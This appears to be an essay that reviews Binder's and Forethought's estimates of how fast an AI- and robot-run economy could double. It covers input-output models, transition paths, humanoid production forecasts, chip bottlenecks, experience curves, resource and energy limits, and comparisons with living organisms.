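The United States also has a rate of 0.54 in this version, 11 per cent below its rate in the detailed table. *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes the gap to the coarser categories, which average efficient and inefficient industries together. The check makes it unlikely that the one-year figure is peculiar to the United States. It can't reveal errors in the method, which is the same for every country, and it omits China, which ships most of the world's humanoid robots. Binder told a reader that he had found no reliable Chinese data but would expect a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

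### Production methods chosen for cheap labour

American firms chose their 2017 methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of his series, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots made labour cheap and firms chose again from methods that already exist or once existed. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

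The most certain way to raise the growth rate is to leave out everything that serves only human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and truck cabs. This raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 in a version of the model that gives each industry its own shortened delay. Bringing average plants closer to the standard of the best ones raises it slightly further.

Another gain comes from cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose one building costs $100 million and lasts 30 years, while another costs $60 million and lasts ten. If the annual cost is interest on the price plus an equal share of the replacement cost, the durable building costs $8.3 million a year at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and the cheaper one costs $9 million. At 80 per cent, the rate von Neumann's model implies for an economy growing that fast, the durable building costs $83 million a year and the cheaper one $54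 million. Firms would then choose the cheaper building and use the savings to expand.

Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8 per cent of the wages they replace, so firms would also use more labour and less machinery. When he combines all these changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28, or 1.41 if he assumes engineers could simplify equipment further.

### Why the rate has fallen since 1947

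Binder also computed the free-labour rate from historical input-output tables and found that it has more than halved since 1947, even though technology has improved greatly. Most progress in manufacturing has consisted of replacing workers with more and better machines, which raised both output per worker and the amount of capital behind each unit of output. The calculation treats labour as free, so saving labour does not raise the von Neumann rate, while the extra capital lowers it.

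Binder illustrates this with a steel mill that employed fifty people in 1947 and one that employs five today but needs far more machinery. On his cost assumptions, replacing the older mill's 45 extra workers would take about eleven robots and a third of a server, costing roughly $485,000 in total. If the older design saved more than that on other equipment compared with the modern one, and used no more ore or fuel, it would suit a robot economy better.

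To measure the possible gain, he has a computer program choose the cheapest method for each good from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He could compare only 97 of the 398 goods across the years, because most of the others had changed too much or had no counterpart in the older tables. The growth rate is 1.12 if he uses only the goods that are easiest to compare and leaves out what serves human workers. It is between 1.69 and 1.84 with all 97 goods, better management and less durable equipment.

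The upper part of Binder's range is much less secure than the results from 2017 methods. The AI model Claude estimated the limits on how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support these estimates. He also warns against taking the effect of substituting labour for machinery too seriously, because the evidence comes from small changes in wages and he applies it to a collapse in the price of labour. The figure of 0.88, a doubling time of about nine and a half months, involves far fewer guesses.

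The decline since 1947 also shows that better technology does not automatically make an economy copy itself faster. An invention that saves labour but requires more machinery would slow a robot economy's growth, so engineers there would have good reason to look for inventions that save capital instead.

### Dollars in place of tonnes

The tables record dollar values, but growth depends on physical things such as steel and electricity. Binder argues that the entries are detailed enough to track the physical quantities closely. The general level of prices does not affect the growth rate. In the example with two goods, doubling the price of steel would double every entry for steel and leave the growth rate unchanged.

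The model runs into trouble when one category contains very different products, because it treats them as interchangeable. A dollar of electronics, for example, may be a simple connector or part of an advanced chip. One reader suggested that the most advanced chip plants might be the real bottleneck, since they are complex and slow to expand. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could compensate for slow construction by starting more plants. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger category. A shortage of chips could still limit growth even though they are a small share of capital.

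The official statistics also value equipment at its depreciated price, which can understate the cost of buying the same capacity new. If a ten-year-old press is worth half its original price but still works as fast as a new one, replacing its capacity costs twice the recorded value. If all equipment kept its full capacity, and the average machine was worth two thirds of its price when new, the true growth rate would be about a third lower than the calculated one. An opposite error partly offsets this one, because much of the recorded depreciation reflects equipment becoming outdated, which would not happen in an economy with fixed technology.

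### Fixed recipes

Keeping the recipes of 2017 biases the estimate downwards because they economise on labour, and upwards because they burn a lot of oil and gas. If the whole economy switched to electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, the rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, before any allowance for delays. With nuclear power, it would fall to 0.50. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, which assumes only that mining and fuel need twice as much capital. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage would not be nearly enough.

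An electrified economy that otherwise used 2017 methods would therefore grow more slowly than the headline figure of 0.59. In his later essay, Binder estimates that its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

### The price of robots and computing

A robot body for $30,000 is cheap by current standards. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and considers a mass-produced price below $100,000 plausible, given what cars cost to make. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but no humanoid on sale can do the full range of factory work at human speed. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked at a third of human speed would cost ten times as much per worker replaced as the $30,000 robot in the model.

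Binder tested such a case by making both robots and computing ten times as expensive. At current use, the growth rate fell from 0.56 to 0.33 and the doubling time rose from 1.2 to 2.1 years. At emergency use, the doubling time rose from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth therefore slows by about 40 per cent, which contradicts Binder's statement in the August essay that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect the growth rate significantly. The economy in his table still doubles in about two years, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on very cheap robots.

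The estimate of computing needs is much less certain. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. The plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so if it extends equally far in both directions, its upper end is a hundred times Carlsmith's figure. A $425,000 share of a data centre would then replace 1.3 workers instead of 130. The capital needed for each worker replaced would rise from about $3,300 to $330,000, which is more than ten times the price of the robot and beyond the range of the tenfold test.

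djbinder concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher "could be a strong drag on economic growth", but expects the problem to pass quickly because the cost of running AI keeps falling. That is reasonable as a forecast, though it relies on technical progress that the calculation is supposed to do without. The brain comparison is also an indirect guide. What matters is how much computing an AI needs to run a robot well, and engineers will be able to measure that once such systems exist.

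### How well tested the estimates are

Binder published the work as a series of posts. He says he wrote the appendices, which contain the mathematics and much of the data, with heavy AI assistance, and that they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised the first part to treat the robot and computing industries more realistically, which moderately lowered the growth rates. He deserves credit for the correction, but the figures are still changing.

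Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Binder and Forethought agree, but their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would give, because they worked from a shared idea. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital. Arnscheidt did much of the early work on the project that became Binder's series, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Trammell and Korinek also expect much faster growth, but they argue from economic theory and did not recalculate Binder's figures.

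The engineer who proposed the Autofac, the miniature machine shop, provides a more independent comparison. In what he called a much cruder analysis, he found that a full-size shop with human staff could double its capital in about a year. Running it day and night and shrinking it to the Autofac's size cut the doubling time to about five weeks, since small machines can work faster. The one-year figure lends some support to Binder's estimate, but it applies to a shop that buys its metal and electricity, so it omits the heavy industries that slow Binder's economy most.

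The American data are public, so others could replicate Binder's calculation without his help. The most useful replication would rebuild the capital matrix from scratch. His input data distinguish 398 industries, but the statistics on capital ownership cover only about 70 broader groups, so the model assigns each industry the figure for its group. A maker of precision bearings, for example, may need far more equipment per dollar of sales than its group's average. If the same is generally true of the industries that matter most for copying machines, the economy would double more slowly than he calculates.

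## From today's economy to steady growth

The doubling times calculated so far apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for copying itself, and no existing economy has that mix. The United States would need much more metal and construction, and more machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, primary metals, such as steel, make up 0.6 per cent of output today and 6.7 per cent in the fastest-growing mix, while construction's share roughly quadruples from 4.7 per cent. Much of today's economy instead makes consumer goods and services, which can't be used to build factories.

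If the economy with two goods, steel and machines, starts with the wrong mix, its early growth does not show its steady rate. With 100 machines and 500 tonnes of steel, it doubled every year. Suppose it starts instead with 100 machines but only 100 tonnes of steel. In the first year, ten machines use up all the steel to make 20 new machines, while the other 90 make 1,800 tonnes of steel. The stock of machines grows by only 20 per cent. In the second year, 90 of the 120 machines can make machines, and the stock grows by 150 per cent, to 300. By then there are 1,500 tonnes of steel, so the proportions are right and both goods double every year from then on.

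### An automated sector fed by outside investment

Binder studies the transition in the second part of his series, and begins with a simple model. Investors divert a share s of the existing economy's output into a separate sector where machines do all the work. That sector reinvests everything it makes. If K is its capital, Y is the output of the old economy, which stays constant, and g is the von Neumann growth rate, then

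dK/dt = gK + sY.

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output requires κ units of capital, this happens at

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/s).

Binder takes 13 per cent as a rough upper limit for s, because that share of American output now goes into structures, equipment and housing. With g = 0.6 and κ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the doubling takes 4.5 years, close to his figure of about five. If investors divert only 0.1 per cent of output, it takes 12.5 years, close to his figure of about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years, because each halving of s adds at most one doubling time of the new sector.

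A single large company could start the process without much help if the new sector could always buy what it needs in the right proportions, as the model assumes. In practice, the sector can't buy more machine tools than have been made, however much money it has.

### Moving the whole economy

Binder's detailed model drops the separate sector and divides the American economy into 71 industries, because the version with 398 took too long to solve. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. Household consumption and net exports stay at today's level, and production methods stay the same except that machines replace the workers.

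The planner's ultimate goal hardly affects the best plan for most of the period. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with a long horizon does best to shift the economy to its fastest-growing mix, let it grow there, and turn towards the final goal only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey takes the motorway even if it means a detour.

Some industries double much faster than others. Machinery and metals double in only months because the United States makes so little of them now. Construction is slower, and utilities are the slowest of the important industries because energy is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities output as the best single measure of the economy's size because all production needs energy.

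| Utilities output compared with the start | Years needed at current plant use | Years needed at emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At emergency plant use, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. The steady doubling time in this version of the model is just under a year, so the economy is growing at nearly its steady rate by the third doubling. The cost of robots and computing causes little of the delay. Even with free labour, the first doubling at current plant use would take 4.1 years.

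These are best cases. The planner knows the future and can direct every industry, whereas real firms would have to learn from prices and orders that the economy needed ten times as many foundries. New plant also starts work as soon as investors pay for it. Because consumption never rises, the share of output saved at emergency use passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth, which Binder admits would be unacceptable in any real economy.

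He then relaxes the last two assumptions. If new capital takes 0.3 to 0.5 years on average to start producing, the first doubling at emergency use takes about four years instead of 2.4. The next table combines such delays with a limit on the share of output the economy saves.

| Highest share of output saved | Average delay | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
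| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

Binder concludes that the first doubling would take roughly four to five years under the most plausible assumptions. That range relies on people investing considerably more than Americans do now. Private investment is about 18 per cent of American output, and when Binder limits saving to 20 per cent, the first doubling takes almost six years before he adds any delays. The range also relies on today's power stations, and switching to solar plants with batteries during the transition would delay the first doubling.

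Other simplifications could make the estimate too long. By the time AI can do all the work, the economy may already have made much of the shift towards making machines, for example by building data centres and the power plants to run them.

When Binder lets the planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts, the first doubling comes at most a few months earlier, even if nothing goes to waste. The United States owns about $50 trillion of this capital, much of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of. The gain is small because most of the capital is in use, and much of the rest is housing.

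Forethought is more optimistic and expects existing capital to speed up the first doublings in the number of robots. Both views can be right, because robot factories are a small part of the economy. Converting a few car plants could multiply robot output without noticeably increasing the supply of electricity.

### The early surge in robot numbers

In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from near zero to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. These figures assume emergency use and a price of $30,000 per robot. The steady doubling time for robots is about a year, but the first doublings come much faster.

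The simple model explains why. Dividing the capital added per year by the capital that already exists gives a growth rate of

g / (1 − e^(−gt)).

With g = 0.6, capital is doubling about every two months when the sector is three months old, every six months after one year, and every 12.6 months after four years, approaching the steady doubling time of 13.9 months. Growth is faster at first because outside investment is large compared with the small stock of capital. The proportional growth rate falls throughout, which is the opposite of hyperbolic growth, where it rises.

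Projecting this surge forward would greatly overestimate the number of robots. Growth from 100,000 robots to 20 million in four years means a doubling about every six months. Another four years at that pace would bring the total to four billion, whereas doubling once a year over the same period would bring it to 320 million.

### How many humanoids people could build

Binder checks his robot numbers against work by the research institute Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because robots can by then do most manual work. They mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, and assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Production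 above 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times as many as were produced in 2025. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, the range Binder quotes. Hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus, with about 50 actuators each, could triple the number of reducers needed per robot.

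Binder also quotes doubling times of 10 to 16 months, but these are for the yearly production of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones after a surge in demand. Denain and Rivière derive them from cases such as American fighter planes, whose yearly production was growing 1.25-fold before the Second World War and 2.8-fold during it. For humanoids, the same method gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They lower that estimate because building new factories and reducers would take much of the first year.

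The two forecasts are roughly consistent. If humanoid production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would make about six million in those three years. By the end of 2031 the total would be between 14 and 21 million, depending on whether production levelled off or kept growing at the same rate. Binder forecasts just over 20 million after four years, though his figure covers only the United States and the other forecast covers the whole world.

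The match only weakly supports the robot-growth hypothesis, because people could produce this surge without robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with a total staff of 40,000 to 120,000. A country could easily find that many workers.

Other forecasts differ enormously. Policy Gradients' *The robot boom has a magnet problem* contrasts Goldman Sachs's low case of 700,000 humanoids a year by 2035 with Musk's prediction of 10 billion in existence by 2040. The low case is only slightly above what today's reducer supply could support, while Musk's prediction would require the stock to double about every ten months from now. Morgan Stanley's forecast is in between, with 13 million in service by 2035 and a billion by 2050, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).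 That would mean the stock doubles about every 2.4 years between those dates.

Much of the disagreement is about what robots will be able to do. Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that building the robots is arguably the easiest part and that demand is the bigger problem. Denain and Rivière don't dispute this. They assume that useful robots exist and ask how quickly factories could make them.

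### The dispute over chips

Every robot also needs computing power. One reader suggested that advanced chip plants might be the real bottleneck, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely, and added that chips might limit growth only after about four doublings.

djbinder's answer that more plants can compensate for slow construction concerned an economy already arranged for fast growth. If a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy doubles every 1.2 years, the economy grows 5.7-fold in the time it takes to build one plant. Chip production then keeps pace only if plants with 4.7 times the existing capacity are always under construction. That is possible in steady growth, but at the start nobody has begun those plants, and new ones can't add to the supply for three years.

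The reply is therefore much stronger for steady growth than for the transition. djbinder cited his transition results as a reason to doubt a bottleneck, but they cover only 71 industries, so they are even less likely to reveal one in advanced chips. Another reader said that the lithography machines that print the finest circuits may be hard to multiply, while older kinds of chip would be much easier.

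*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is more pessimistic. It forecasts that even if capable humanoids arrived tomorrow, the output of advanced chips would grow by only 17 to 18 per cent a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14 per cent without them. At 17 to 18 per cent a year, output would take more than four years to double. The author, who spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip plants, calls the estimate ultimately a guess, and it covers too short a period to rule out faster growth later.

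Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt's *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* finds that a shortage of skilled people will limit AI chip production over the next decade, although a significant expansion is plausible. Binder starts by assuming that AI can do the skilled work, which would remove much of that shortage.

How much this matters depends on how much computing a robot needs. On Binder's central assumption, one AI chip can run almost four robots, so 20 million robots need about five million chips. If each robot needed a hundred times more computing, the same number of robots would need more than 500 million chips, and chip production would determine how fast the number of robots could grow.

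### A tenfold gain with human workers

Production might grow very quickly even before robots can replace people. In the first of Forethought's three stages of an industrial explosion, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and advise them as they work, while other AI systems reorganise whole factories.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice might double each worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management might triple it, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Output might double again as office workers who had lost their jobs to AI moved into manual work. The three factors multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

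The estimate is probably too high unless the stock of machines grows as well. With the standard formula, K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), four times as much effective labour raises output only 2.5-fold if the stock of machines stays the same. Adding the full threefold gain from management would raise output about 7.6-fold in total.

None of this is exponential growth in the sense of the hypothesis. A worker who already follows perfect advice can't become twice as productive again by following more of it, and office workers can change jobs only once. The extra output does not produce more workers, so the growth does not sustain itself. On a graph, though, the rise could look exponential for years. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so if it took five years, output would double every 18 months on average. It would then level off, unless robots had begun to replace the workers by then.

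## Learning, scarcity and the physical limits

With fixed technology and unlimited inputs, the number of robots would grow at a constant percentage rate. In practice, manufacturers would get better at making robots, which would raise the rate, and miners would have to work poorer ore, which would lower it. Both effects would change as the industry grew, so growth would probably be close to exponential for only part of the expansion.

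### Learning by building

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. An experience curve shows how many times production must double for the cost to halve. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures from other industries. They expect the robot stock to double one to five times before robots become twice as easy to make, at which point the growth rate would double too.

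Let n be the number of doublings this takes. The growth rate is then

g = g0(N/N0)^(1/n),

because n doublings multiply N by 2^n, which multiplies g by 2. The number of robots added per year, gN, is proportional to N^(1 + 1/n). This is the growth equation from earlier with r = 1 + 1/n, so growth is hyperbolic for any n, and the stock becomes infinite after n/g0 years.

With n = 3 and g0 = 0.69, that happens after about 4.3 years. The first doubling takes almost 11 months, the tenth about six weeks and the thirtieth less than ten hours. The table applies the same formula to Forethought's other figures.

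| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 1.4 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 4.3 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 2.9 to 7.2 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 1.4 to 14.5 |
| Energy and agriculture | 2 to 10 | 2.9 to 14.5 |

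The figures are not all comparable. ARK Invest, an investment firm, gives no raw data for its robot curve. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy come from a study that counts research spending instead of units produced. Davidson and Hadshar apply these figures to robots by assuming that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

The formula also assumes that learning continues indefinitely, that new robots start work immediately, and that everything robots need gets cheaper as their number rises. The last assumption is especially doubtful. Ten doublings from 100,000 humanoids would produce about 100 million, and their makers would learn a lot. Steelmakers would gain almost no extra experience, because at 100 kg each the robots would weigh only 10 million tonnes, and miners already extract 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year. Most of the capital in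 an automated economy is in industries like steel and construction, so cheaper robots alone would raise its growth rate only a little. Forethought acknowledges that a single type of equipment with a poor experience curve could hold back the rest.

Costs may also fall because production uses less labour, but this no longer helps once robots make labour cheap. The decline in Binder's growth rate since 1947 is strong evidence against assuming that ordinary experience curves would apply to a robot economy.

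A reader of Forethought's essay made the opposite objection, that superintelligent AI would learn more than human engineers from each doubling. This is plausible for design mistakes, which an AI could catch in simulation, but less convincing for facts learned only through long use, such as how quickly a bearing wears out in a dusty mine.

### Construction time limits the acceleration

Even very productive factories have to wait for new factories to be finished. Binder illustrates this with a one-sector model. Let a be the amount of new capital that one unit of capital produces in a year, and T the delay before new capital starts work. The capital that enters service today comes from the output of the stock that existed T years ago, so

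dK/dt = aK(t − T).

If K grows at rate g, the earlier stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT), which gives

g = a·exp(−gT).

The delay reduces growth more when growth is faster, because the stock was much smaller than it is now when work on today's new capital began. The table shows the effect of a six-month delay.

| Capital productivity a, per year | Doubling time without delay | Growth rate with T = 0.5 | Doubling time with T = 0.5 |
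|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 0.70 | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.65 | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 5.72 | 6 weeks |

A tenfold gain in productivity therefore makes growth less than four times as fast, and the next tenfold gain only about doubles the growth rate. At high productivity, the growth rate rises roughly with the logarithm of a.

A delay before new capital starts work removes the infinity from the experience-curve example. Suppose that a starts at 1 and doubles with every three doublings of the stock, and that the delay is half a year. A step-by-step calculation shows that 30 doublings then take between eight and nine years, instead of 4.3. By the end of that period, the stock doubles about once a month. Growth is still faster than exponential, but the delay acts as a minimum generation time, so the stock is finite on every date.

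Engineers would shorten the delays too. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and suggests that robot crews could put up most structures in three to six months. The average delay would be about half that, since builders install some materials just before the end. But concrete has to harden, furnace linings crack if heated too quickly, and an advanced chip now spends about 90 days in production.

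Long delays slow growth without stopping it. In Binder's input-output model of the American economy, when plants run at emergency levels, a two-year delay for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year. At that rate, the economy would still double every 17 months.

### Metals

As an industry grows, miners use up the best ore first. Binder assumes that the capital needed for mining is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, the share of metal in it. If the grade halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Smelting costs stay the same because smelters receive concentrate of the same quality.

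Copper is probably the scarcest metal that industry uses in bulk. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. People still use nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined, so doubling the world's capital would take about 800 million more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the copper content of ore would then fall to 0.37 per cent, and that mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne of copper as they do today. For an economy ten times as large as today's, it estimates a copper content of 0.15 per cent and 3.3 times as much capital per tonne.

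In rock with less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from those grains. An economy ten times today's size that used copper in the same proportion would need about 7 billion more tonnes. Estimates of all remaining deposits, including undiscovered ones, are only 5 to 6 billion tonnes, so such an economy would have to use less copper relative to its size.

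Aluminium is extremely abundant and could replace much of the copper. An aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one has about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large, which matters little in a water pump but could be a problem in a robot's wrist.

Compact motors also need strong magnets. Magnets that work at high temperatures contain 2 to 4 per cent dysprosium, a rare earth element that comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets avoid this problem but are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure of stored energy.

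None of this has much effect on the calculated growth rate, because metal mining uses little capital. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, the rate at emergency use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. However, the calculation is based on cost, so it would not show a shortage that extra mining could not relieve. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, so electronics makers would have to find substitutes long before resorting to that.

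The robots themselves need little metal. One 100 kg humanoid for every living person would weigh about 0.8 billion tonnes in total, a third of the iron ore mined in a year. The factories, power stations and cables needed to build and power them would use far more.

### Oil and the switch to electricity

Fuel is a more serious problem than metal because people burn most of it. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels of oil and could recover roughly 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 billion to one trillion barrels. Building an economy five times today's size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than the recoverable oil that remains. Natural gas would become scarce at about eight to ten times today's capital. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

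The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes a claim that the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times as much GDP. The limit for oil would come well before that. When a reader pointed out that companies already turn gas and coal into oil, Binder replied that his oil limit applies to today's production methods and that many substitutes exist.

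Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used resources more efficiently, replaced them or mined more. A reader objected that people spent most of history at the Malthusian limit, where the amount of good land limited the population. Both descriptions fit the periods they cover. Recent history gives good reason to expect substitutes for copper and oil, but it covers too little growth to show that people would keep finding them through another thirty doublings.

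Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth, mainly because of the batteries needed. The table shows how many years the economy would take to double if a single source supplied all the power. These times are calculated from Binder's growth rates at emergency plant use and exclude construction delays. On the same basis, the economy would double in 0.9 years with today's fuels.

| Power source | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
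|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without batteries | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Wind | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The 2030 and 2035 columns assume technical progress, which the rest of the calculation excludes. At 2023 costs, solar power with batteries gives a doubling time of 1.9 years, more than twice as long as with fossil fuels. Expensive energy could therefore halve the growth rate, but growth would still be exponential once the switch to solar was complete.

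### How energy sets a speed limit

Sunlight won't run out on any relevant timescale, but making solar panels takes energy. A panel's energy payback time is how long it needs to produce the energy that went into making it. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. If all the energy goes into making more panels, their number can grow by at most 0.1 a day. In general,

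g ≤ 1 / payback time,

so the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693 times the payback time, or about seven days here. Every factory, mine and robot needs energy, so the rest of the economy can't keep growing faster than its power supply. Greater efficiency could stretch the supply for a while, but making materials requires a minimum amount of energy that no technology can avoid.

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. One reader of Forethought's essay therefore thought that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself nearly as fast as the essay suggested. Another replied that this is a limit of current panels, not of physics, and mentioned duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a day or two.

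Binder's calculations in the fourth part of his series support the second reader. He designed a minimal solar power system to last one year instead of the usual 25. The panel is a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and rolls out over the ground, where steel staples hold it down. Its light-absorbing layers are made of materials called perovskites, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, the film would average 40 watts per square metre. Making it would take about 4 MJ per square metre, and it would generate that much energy in a little over a day.

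Power is also needed at night and away from where it is generated. Adding batteries and a 1,000 km transmission line raises the payback time to 10.4 days. Nearly two thirds of the energy then goes into electrical equipment, mainly the line.

The factories that make the system take energy to build as well. In a slow-growing economy, they would spread this cost over decades of production. In a population of factories that grows at rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, so much less output has shared the cost. If P is the payback time without factories and S measures the energy tied up in them, the growth rate satisfies

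g(P + gS) = 1.

For the system with batteries and a long line, P is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. This gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in production and construction raise the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's other designs range from 9 to 23 days, and the shortest doubling time remains between about ten days and a month even with up to twelve days of delay at each link in the supply chain. If the factories were as capital-intensive as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days instead of 13.

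The short payback time depends mainly on making everything thin and letting it wear out after a year. No company yet makes the perovskite film at scale, and the catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also assumes that robot labour is abundant. The AI model Claude helped design the system and estimated how light each factory could be, and nobody has tested whether such factories would work.

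The result is a speed limit only for systems like this one. A better design could grow faster, since the payback time would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days if making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy. The economy as a whole could also grow much more slowly. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to multiply than the power supply, because their supply chains are longer and their manufacturing is more complex.

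Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out once the system produced about 100 terawatts, only two and a half doublings above the world's present power use of 18 terawatts. But seawater contains more iodine, and a different film might not need caesium.

If learning halved the doubling time after every three doublings, a stock of robots that began by doubling every year would reach the 16-day limit after about 14 doublings. Growth could not speed up much further without a better power system, so it would become exponential.

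### Organisms, nanotechnology and small machines

Living things copy themselves much faster than any factory, so Forethought uses them to estimate how fast robots could eventually double. Some bacteria double in hours but are too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and grow from egg to adult in seven days at 29°C. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could in principle become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of about 29 hours. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable upper limit on the speed of robot growth.

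The comparison with flies and rats leaves out their food. Fly larvae eat sugar and protein made by other organisms, and rats may eat grain that took a season to grow. In terms of closure, these animals import almost all their materials, much like the Cornell robot that assembled a copy of itself from ready-made cubes.

Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on light, air, water and minerals. The fastest kinds double every couple of hours in good conditions. But Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances. An industrial economy has to do all three, and these functions account for most of the energy his solar power system needs.

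One reader thought Davidson and Hadshar had their limit backwards, since an organism that doubles in a day proves that such a speed is possible and doesn't rule out a faster one. The logic is right, but it applies only to things that do what the organism does, and a fruit fly provides no evidence about how quickly anything could make steel. Another reader suggested growing large amounts of fly-like tissue and reshaping it into big working bodies, as metamorphosis turns a maggot into a fly. No one knows how to do this on the scale of a construction robot.

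The last stage of Forethought's industrial explosion involves nanotechnology, hypothetical machines built at close to atomic scale. Small machines have more surface for their weight, so they can take in material faster. Binder replies that they would still need power at night and in places without sunlight, and that their batteries and cables would face the same physical limits as ordinary ones. Under those limits, he expects doubling times of weeks. If the machines worked only where and when the sun shone, he can't rule out doubling times of several days for the power supply.

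The engineer who proposed the Autofac made a similar argument for machines that people could build with present methods. Most industrial processes run N times as fast in machines 1/N the size, although each product weighs only 1/N³ as much. Ovens, heat flow and electric motors don't follow this rule, so he chose N = 5 for his five-week estimate. He answered the objection that miniature products have little value by arguing that a tiny economy could first multiply and then build a full-sized one.

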